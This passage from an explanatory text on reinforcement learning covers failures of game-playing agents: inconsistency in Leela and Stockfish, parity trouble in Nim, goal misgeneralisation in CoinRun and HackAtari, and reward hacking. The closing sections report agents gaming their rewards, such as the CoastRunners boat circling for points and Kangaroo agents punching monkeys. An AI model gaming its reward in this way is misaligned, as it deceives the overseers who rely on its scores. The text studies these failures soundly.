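Small contradictions were common, while large ones appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). Swapping the sides caused the fewest failures, probably because Leela's network always receives the board from the point of view of the player to move. Some failures were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

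More search reduced failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues raised the number of simulations from 400 to 3,200, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a gap they counted as a failure. If that trend continued, cutting failures by 99% would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Random sampling also understates the worst cases, so a tester who wants to know how badly a program can fail has to search for failures deliberately. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that started from random positions, kept those with the largest contradictions, altered them and repeated the process. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did in the same number of positions, even though Leela was running 1,600 simulations each time.

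### The same checks on Stockfish

Stockfish 15.1 still let users choose between its neural network and its hand-written evaluation, so Fluri and colleagues could test both with the same search method. They first adjusted how many positions each version searched until it scored about half the points against Leela. This took about 81,000 positions per move with the network and about 4.1 million with the hand-written evaluation (another passage in their appendix gives 1.4 million). They later reran the hand-written version with 81,000 positions per move. The table gives the share of positions with a gap above 0.25.

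| Check | Neural, 81,000 searched | Hand-written, 4.1 million searched | Hand-written, 81,000 searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Swapped sides | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the hand-written version was more consistent than the network on all four checks, although it did slightly worse on forced moves if smaller gaps count too. But it had searched about 50 times as many positions. With equal search, its advantage mostly disappeared, and it failed more than three times as often as the network on rotated boards. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

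The swapped-sides check supports that reading. A hand-written formula like Shannon's always passes it, because swapping the colours only reverses the sign of the score. Stockfish's failures on this check therefore probably come from its search, where searching moves in a different order can change which lines the program cuts short.

Fluri and colleagues warn that Leela's 0.2% on the recommended-move check, against Stockfish's 5.1%, does not show that the self-taught player is far more consistent, because the two programs use the ends of the scale differently. Leela gives a score of +1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning as soon as its advantage is large enough, which makes the differences between its scores look bigger. The fair comparison is between the two versions of Stockfish, and neither is clearly more consistent.

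Endgame tablebases allow a stricter test because they show which scores or moves are wrong. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used them to count Leela's wrong moves in endings with three and four pieces. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the method to Stockfish as well as Leela. Both papers tested the networks with and without search, since search may correct a network's mistakes.

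Search doesn't correct all of the network's errors. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12 in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network ranked the move that starts the mate second, behind a rook check, and the program still hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis note that an alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. As in Plaskett's Puzzle, Leela was worst at lines that a program can settle by brute-force calculation.

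### Nim, a game with a known solution

Researchers can check every move a player makes in Nim, because the correct play is known for every position. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, write each heap in binary and count the 1s in every column. A column with an odd count gets a 1 in the result, and a column with an even count gets a 0. This result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the sum looks like this:

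| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9. A player who faces a nim-sum of 0 loses against perfect play, because any move changes a single heap and so makes the nim-sum nonzero. From every other position, some move brings the nim-sum to 0. Here the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, which leaves 1, 3, 5 and 7, with an even number of 1s in every column. No other first move works. The heap of 7, for example, would have to grow to 14, and heaps can only shrink. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines, and the program will play every position perfectly.

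Each column of the nim-sum is a parity, meaning that it depends only on whether the heap sizes, written in binary, have an odd or even number of 1s in that column. Neural networks are bad at learning parity. They usually learn by finding features that partly predict the answer and combining them. In chess, an extra queen is a good sign even if you can't see half the board. Parity has no such partial clues. Among the three-digit binary strings that start with 1, two have an odd number of 1s (100 and 111) and two have an even number (101 and 110), so knowing the first digit doesn't help you predict the parity. Knowing the first two digits doesn't help either. A network has to use every digit correctly before it does better than guessing.

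Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim and judged them by two standards. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and can do so by steering the game into positions it knows. An expert finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. These standards can differ greatly. If a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the only winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap. After that, the players can only remove single counters until the board is empty, so a player can be a champion by memorising one move. An expert would also have to count the remaining heaps correctly in every other position.

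They trained players for games with five heaps (of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), six heaps (adding one of 11) and seven heaps (adding another of 13).

| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Rating against the player's own earlier versions | rose quickly | rose slowly | stalled after about 420 rounds |
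| Network correctly judged who was winning | about 90% | over 60% | about 50% |
| Positions that the player to move can win | 90% | 92.5% | 94% |

The last row, which follows from the nim-sum rule, makes the row above it hard to interpret. A network that always answered "winning" would be right in 90% of five-heap positions, the same as the trained network. With seven heaps, it would do far better than the trained network, at least if positions were sampled uniformly. The accuracy of the network's move choices is better evidence. Its top-ranked move was right much more often than a random move with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven.

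In the five-heap game, the network favoured the winning move from the starting position but a losing one just one move later. It gave the winning opening move a probability of 97.9%. If the opponent instead moves first and takes two counters from the heap of 7, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. More than four million simulations did not correct the mistake. The shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search had tried the winning move about once after 65,536 simulations and about nine times by the end.

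With six heaps, the search found a winning move in one test position even though the four moves the network rated highest were all losing. With seven heaps, the network spread its probabilities almost evenly from the first move and rated every resulting position as about even. The starting position has three winning moves, including taking 7 from the heap of 11 and 11 from the heap of 13. After more than four million simulations, those two moves had each received about 1% of the search. In comments published by Queen Mary University of London in *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis concludes that impressive performance doesn't prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

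### Separating the network from the training method

Zhou and Riis ran two controls to find out why training failed. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every position, and kept the rest of the five-heap training the same. The tables chose the right move about twice as often as the network and reached about 80% accuracy. Self-play and search had therefore produced usable training data, but the network had failed to learn from it. The tables had no clear advantage, however, in judging who was winning.

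This control is limited because a table learns nothing about a position until the player visits it. That is manageable with 3,840 positions, but the test doesn't show that self-play would produce good training data for all 645,120 positions of the seven-heap game, where the network did worst.

The other control kept the network and changed the game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. The best strategy is then to take one counter each turn, which delays running out of moves for as long as possible and doesn't require calculating parity. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. That rules out some explanations, such as a faulty program or an unreadable description of the board. It is weaker evidence that parity alone caused the trouble, because "always take one" is about as easy as a strategy can be.

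Zhou and Riis do not claim that AlphaZero-style training can never master Nim. They did not try every design, and the small network they used processes the heaps in order, although order is irrelevant in Nim. The network's input also matters. According to *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, a network given only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn a simpler rule for undoing the effect of the opponent's last move.

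### Games that lead players astray

Nim has an exact rule that a network may not discover. Other games are hard because the easiest rewards lead away from the best strategy. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) used four small video games of this kind to compare A2C, a reinforcement learner, with six programs that plan by tree search. A2C learns from the screen and the score and does not plan ahead. The planners had no training, but they could try out actions in a simulator and had 40 milliseconds to choose each action.

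The games set different traps:

- In DeceptiCoins, a few nearby coins lure the player into a path from which it cannot return to a richer one.
- In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point, and the tenth kills the player and costs 20 points.
- In Flower, flowers gain value if the player leaves them to grow.
- In Invest, the player can hand points to three bankers, who later return more than they took.

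| Game | Reinforcement learner | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 | 6.8 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 | 1.0 |

The learner came last at WaferThinMints, although its training there had not fully converged. At Invest it beat five of the six planners. A different planner came first in each game, and the one that was best at Invest scored −2.7 at WaferThinMints. That planner tries to work out general rules as it plays, so, like the learner, it could wrongly infer from nine good mints that the tenth would be good too. Bontrager and colleagues call the comparison one of apples and oranges, because the planners had a simulator and the learner had training time.

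How the learner failed is more informative than its scores. In Flower, it got worse with practice because it became faster at collecting flowers. At first it was slow enough that the flowers had time to grow, but later it picked them while they were worth little.

In Invest, all five trained agents developed the same odd routine. They gave three points to the green banker, ran to a far corner, waited there until the banker returned with five points, and then ran back to invest again. The corner had no effect on the payment. The walk happened to take about as long as the banker did, so the agents had apparently learned that investing and then touching the corner produced a reward. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the "superstitions" of pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed at fixed intervals. The detour slowed the agents down. The agents also ignored the red banker, who turns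 7 points into 15 in 60 time steps and so earns twice as much per step as the green one.

People who had seen only the scores would have called these agents fairly good at Invest. Few would have predicted the trips to the corner, and the scores gave no indication that moving the walls might break the routine.

### Is the reward or the network to blame?

In five-heap Nim, most of the evidence suggests that the network causes the poor play, since a lookup table learned better moves from the same kind of training. But learning from results makes the network's task harder. Self-play labels every position with the final result of the game, even if the winner was losing until the opponent blundered. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network learning parity no better than guessing. Networks that play chess also learn from imperfect results,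 but a wrong label probably does less damage there because many features of a position carry some information.

In Invest, learning from reward is the more likely cause. The agents began by investing with all three bankers at random. Each investment deducts points immediately and returns them much later, so the agents learned to avoid the bankers, starting with the slowest. Once an agent stops visiting a banker, it gets no more evidence that investing there gains points. The robot's table in the corridor example could go wrong in the same way, because an entry that drops early stays low if it is never updated again. A better network would not solve this unless the agent also explored more.

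Neither cause is enough to explain the contradictions in chess. Stockfish's network learned mostly from scores produced by other evaluations, not from winning and losing its own games, and the hand-written evaluation is not a neural network at all. Both versions of Stockfish still broke all four rules. Like Leela, both stop searching before the end of the game and estimate the outcome.

Learned players are not always less reliable than hand-written ones. AlphaZero lost only 6 of 1,000 ordinary chess games to the hand-written Stockfish, and the consistency checks found no clear advantage for hand-written evaluation once both versions searched equally far. Learned players did worse where one exact calculation decides the game and the position has no visible features that indicate the answer, as with a forced checkmate or a Nim heap. The hand-written Nim program plays perfectly because it uses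 a complete theory of the game, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. Chess has no such theory, so the people who wrote Stockfish's evaluation had to estimate, as learned players do.

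## Why can an agent with a correct reward still learn the wrong task?

The robot in the corridor had a correct reward, yet it would keep going right if someone moved the dock to the left. "Reach the dock" and "go right" earned the same reward every time in training, so nothing separated the two. Researchers have shown that much larger agents fail in the same way by changing the games they were trained on and watching what they do.

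### Two goals that earn the same reward

Suppose a designer wants an agent to collect a coin, and the coin is at the right end of every training level. A second designer uses the same levels but wants the agent to reach the right end. Each writes a reward that gives 10 points when the agent gets there, so the same actions get the same rewards. If the two training runs also start from the same random weights and use the same random numbers, they produce exactly the same network. Once someone moves the coin away from the right end, that network can't satisfy both designers.

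Each reward is correct, but neither determines which goal the agent will pursue in a new level, a problem called underdetermination. That depends on the inductive bias of the network and its training method, meaning their built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn a proxy, a goal that goes along with the intended one in training, when the proxy is easier to learn. For example, an agent can learn to run to the right without learning to recognise a coin. A proxy may also come up more often than the intended goal, so the agent gets more practice at it. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

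The proxy and the true goal don't have to coincide in every training level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyzes what happens when a few levels separate them. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than $C$, where returns range from 0 to 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets later.

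Consider a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. In each distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, so its average shortfall in training is at most $\alpha$. Later, it can lose more than $C$ in each distinguishing level:

$$\text{shortfall in training} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{shortfall afterwards} > \beta C$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.5, the policy comes within 0.01 of the best possible training score and then loses more than 0.45 in use. Training seldom finds the exact best policy, so a developer might well accept a shortfall of 0.01. The proof shows only that such a policy exists among those that training could settle on, and experiments are needed to find out how often training settles on one.

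### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

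The success rate alone would not have shown this, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication with 100,000 training levels, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, measuring how often an agent would get a coin it could not see. Their trained agents got the coin slightly more often than this, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

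A few training levels that separated the two goals made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Even in those levels, an agent running to the right would often have hit the coin, so if the replication's figures apply, the agent lost its reward by ignoring the coin in fewer than 1 in 100 training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was also enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

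This doesn't work as easily in every game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Some researchers therefore choose training levels to separate the goals.

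Two further experiments involved other kinds of proxy:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow line somewhere in a maze | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the maze with the yellow line, colour and shape had always appeared together during training. The agent's choice is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, and the reward had not determined whether shape or colour mattered. In the game with the chests, keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good way to open more chests. In the test, only half the keys were useful. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

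### What had the CoinRun agent learned?

The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, which was also always there in training, rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they went through it and kept going right.

The agents also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates the return from the current position. Training uses these estimates to improve the policy. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell as the agent passed through. So the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to go right,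 although both had trained together on a reward for reaching the coin.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain how AI systems can acquire unintended goals. It describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, but an agent with that goal should have stopped at the wall. Researchers can easily describe an agent's goal too precisely when several descriptions fit its behavior. Forecasting which goal an agent will pursue is harder still, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies that problem in a simplified setting.

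### Losing a skill or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent in a new situation may also get stuck or walk into an enemy, which Langosco and colleagues call a capability failure. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more harm this way than an incompetent one does by accident.

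To tell the two failures apart, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, which may or may not be the intended one. The other is that it is following an arbitrary rule with no goal. They tested this in a small grid where any accessible square could be a goal:

- A policy that reached its goal wherever they put it had a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed.
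- A policy that went to the goal's old location also had a probability of 0.9999.
- A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07.

The method therefore correctly classified the second policy as pursuing a goal, and the policy's low reward showed that the goal was wrong. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so for CoinRun the researchers watched the agents and changed the levels instead. The definition is also incomplete because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, Langosco and colleagues do not formally define what counts as low reward. Without a baseline, the 59% success rate in CoinRun could seem decent.

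### Making the games easier

If an agent does worse in a changed game, the new version may simply be harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by making the games easier. For example, an agent that has learned to cross a road through traffic should have no trouble when the cars stop.

HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations of at least 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, for instance, one memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball. Most other variations change a colour, remove a danger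 or move an object.

The main test covered 32 variations of 17 games. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from the pixels on the screen. One was DQN, a later version of the 2013 Atari agents, and three were its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN). The fifth was PPO, the training method that Langosco and colleagues also used. The sixth was IMPALA, which has a more complex network and collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Each agent had usually trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or more than five weeks of non-stop play. None had trained on the variations.

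For comparison, 160 people completed an online experiment, and the researchers analysed data from 128 of them after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. (The paper elsewhere gives the number as 134.) Each person played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original version for 15 minutes and then played a variation for another 15. They were not expert players and could earn a bonus for high scores.

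The table gives average scores on the original game and then on the variation, for seven of the 15 games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
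| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. People's scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players may have been tired, or may have learned a safe path that didn't work in the new maze. The people, too, may have learned something specific to the original game, though they lost a smaller share of their performance than any of the pixel-based agents.

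The failure in Boxing is especially striking because changing a boxer from white to red doesn't affect how the game plays. All six kinds of agent scored between 77 and 99 on the original game, but between −1 and −7 on the recolored one.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Blüml and colleagues measure the change in performance relative to an agent that plays at random:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

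Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the random agent's score on the same version. In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21, and random play gets −20.62 on both versions. PPO's lead over random play shrinks from 38.62 points to 5.62, a loss of 85%. IMPALA loses only 10%. People gain 55%, but this is a gain of only three points, which looks large as a percentage because their starting score was low, and they were still losing badly.

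In raw scores, IMPALA's average was higher than the participants' on 12 of the 15 original games, but on only five of the variations. The comparison therefore still favours people when percentages are left out, although the two were nearly level on Freeway.

The experiment's design probably helped the human players in two ways. First, they always played the variation last, after only about half an hour with the original, so part of their improvement could come from practice, whereas the agents had finished learning. Second, people read a description of the game's objective, scoring and controls before they played. An example page for Freeway also mentions the change, with the words "All cars are stopped." The agents had to infer the purpose of the game from the screen and the reward alone.

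The people in the experiment knew that the chicken has to cross the road, so they didn't need to infer it from the score, and they had seen roads before. The experiment shows that people with this knowledge adapt better than agents without it, but not how well people would do if they, too, had learned the task from reward alone.

### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. Members of the same research group had found in 2024 that agents use the paddle's position to work out where to meet the ball. In the original game, this shortcut earns as much reward as watching the ball, so training does little to remove it. The agents have trouble when the opponent stands still because its paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

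People who checked what the agent was looking at would probably have missed this. Researchers often make importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For a PPO agent playing Pong, the map highlights the ball and both paddles, exactly what anyone who knows the game would expect a good player to watch. It shows that the opponent's paddle matters to the agent, but not that the agent uses it to locate the ball. The researchers had to change how the opponent moved to discover that. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses both methods, comparing what agents attend to in Breakout with how well they cope when the colours change.

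IMPALA's small loss in Pong shows that some agents depend on this shortcut less than others. It isn't clear what made IMPALA different. Blüml and colleagues point to its training method, but they also suggest that changing the network helps more than changing the algorithm. Their paper contradicts itself on whether PPO used the same kind of network as IMPALA, so it is hard to separate the two explanations.

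The low scores alone don't show that an agent was pursuing the wrong goal, although Blüml and colleagues describe all of these agents as misaligned. The Pong agent still seems to be trying to return the ball but can't find it, so its failure is closer to a loss of capability. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo but can also earn points by punching monkeys. The agents learned to prioritize punching, and once the monkeys were gone, they scored nothing, although people showed that many points were still available. This looks more like a wrong goal, but the game's score had rewarded punching, so the reward was part of the problem.

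### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

A natural remedy is to tell the agent which objects are on the screen. Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of object-centric agent, all trained with PPO. Some saw a simplified picture with the background removed, using a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025). Others received a list of objects and their positions. Agents called SCoBots used this kind of information to choose actions with decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions about the situation.

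Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, because an object's colour no longer matters once a program has identified the object as the player's boxer. SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on nine of the 15 games and about 20% overall, the smallest overall loss of any agent in the study.

Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance for every object-centric agent. An object list for Pong contains the opponent's paddle as well as the ball, and an agent can learn to follow either. The designers had told the agents what the objects were, but the agents still had to learn how those objects mattered to the task. Some of the agents with simplified pictures had trained on only 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the others, which weakens the comparison.

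### How far the results reach

The study covers old games with simple graphics, and the results may not carry over to more realistic tasks. The variations also have no common scale of difficulty, so it is hard to judge how serious a given drop in performance is. In Bank Heist, for example, the variation replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player, and it changes the reward for robbing a bank. Every pixel-based agent's score fell to zero, but people also did slightly worse, so the variation hardly made the game simpler.

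IMPALA's results also suggest that the paper's title is too sweeping. Its average score across all the variations was still higher than that of professional game testers on the original games. The average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few enormous scores can't explain it. An agent can evidently play many altered games very well and still score nothing in a version of Kangaroo without enemies.

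Other researchers have since adopted HackAtari as a test. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, used 25 colour variations of Breakout. One of HackAtari's main limitations is that it edits the game's memory, so it can change only what the game stores there. It can remove Kangaroo's monkeys, but it can't move the ladders. Members of the original group addressed this in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change the rules directly in the code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on variations without further training. The agents again did worse on most variations, including simplifications and changes only to how objects looked. Some of the shortcuts, such as those in Kangaroo and Bank Heist, were the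 same as in the original games.

The new results therefore don't depend on memory editing, but they come from the same group and use only one training method. Delfosse and colleagues did not expect agents trained on the original games to work directly on the rebuilt versions, because tiny differences in timing or random numbers can be enough to break a policy. A low score after a change may therefore sometimes reflect general fragility rather than a particular shortcut. To show that an agent relies on a shortcut, researchers need to change one specific cue, such as by keeping the opponent in Pong still, and preferably also test a similar change that leaves that cue alone.

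Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their variations change the objective or the best way to play, which makes the scores ambiguous. For example, their software can turn a bonus into a penalty. An agent that keeps collecting the former bonus will score badly even though it is doing what its training reward encouraged.

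## What happens when an agent can earn the reward without doing the task?

The agents that punched monkeys in Kangaroo earned points for doing so. In reward hacking, the reward does not fully capture the task, so the agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal.

Usually a better reward was possible and the designer didn't find it. For some tasks, though, no reward of the usual kind would work.

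### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This is true whether the designer defines the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take.

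One example is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never turns. The state is just the agent's position, so moving left from a square must earn the same reward whether the agent has been going left all along or has just turned.

A smaller, invented case shows where the contradiction comes from. A robot passes two doors and should open exactly one of them, no matter which. It earns $a_1$ for opening the first door and $a_0$ for leaving it shut, and $b_1$ or $b_0$ for the second door. Opening only the first door has to earn more than opening both:

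$$a_1 + b_0 > a_1 + b_1, \quad \text{so } b_0 > b_1$$

Opening only the second door has to earn more than opening neither:

$$a_0 + b_1 > a_0 + b_0, \quad \text{so } b_1 > b_0$$

No choice of reward values satisfies both requirements. The problem disappears if the state also records whether the first door is open, because the designer can then reward opening the second door only when the first is shut. Alternatively, the designer can write the reward as a small state machine that tracks what has happened so far.

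The theorem is therefore less limiting than it sounds. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a later reply (2022), stresses that the limits apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. It also discusses another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one of these policies above the other, but few designers would want one that did. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that another way to avoid these limits is to use a reward made of several numbers, which can always single out a chosen set of policies as long as those policies don't act at random.

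Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It needs a complete description of the environment and of the acceptable policies, which designers of practical systems rarely have. In one test, the agent had to cross a small grid containing a fire, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. Agents trained on the standard reward for this grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned policies slightly different from these two, even though that reward looks sensible.

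They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. This matters for anyone who trains an agent in one environment and uses it in another.

### When is a stand-in reward safe?

Designers may know exactly how to measure success and still train an agent on a different reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that the true measure is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which makes it hard to learn from. Experts then replace it with a substitute, called a proxy, that gives more frequent feedback and that they design largely by trial and error.

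Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy is safe to maximise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

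If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy return can never lower its true return.

In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The numbers below are the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Choice on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
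| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

In the first row, it is safe to leave out one room but not two. Treating the rooms as equal is safe unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. Both limits would be hard to guess without doing the calculations.

Even the two safe rows are safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers agents that can act at random. For these agents, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in exactly the same order or one gives every policy the same value. In the first row, for example, a robot that cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else averages 0.6 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day averages 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true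 reward. The first robot scores higher under the proxy, even though it does much less of the work.

This is because a designer can adjust a policy's probabilities slightly in any direction, and the proxy and the true reward each have one direction in which they rise fastest. Unless those directions are the same, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. The same holds among policies that do well on the proxy or are nearly deterministic, because they can still vary a little in every direction. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always some safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

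Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A tiny disagreement about two terrible policies makes a pair of reward functions hackable. So does a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even if training is unlikely to produce it. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking based on the proxy alone, but it doesn't imply that an agent will hack its reward. Any guarantee has to come from limiting what the agent can do or how far training optimizes the proxy.

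### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats, and most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

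The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

OpenAI used the racing game's own score as the reward instead of designing one, as Mnih and colleagues had done for Atari. The score worked for human players because they already knew what a race is. OpenAI suggested having agents imitate people, since most people would try to finish the race, or asking people to judge the agent's runs. A very small amount of feedback from these judgments might have been enough.

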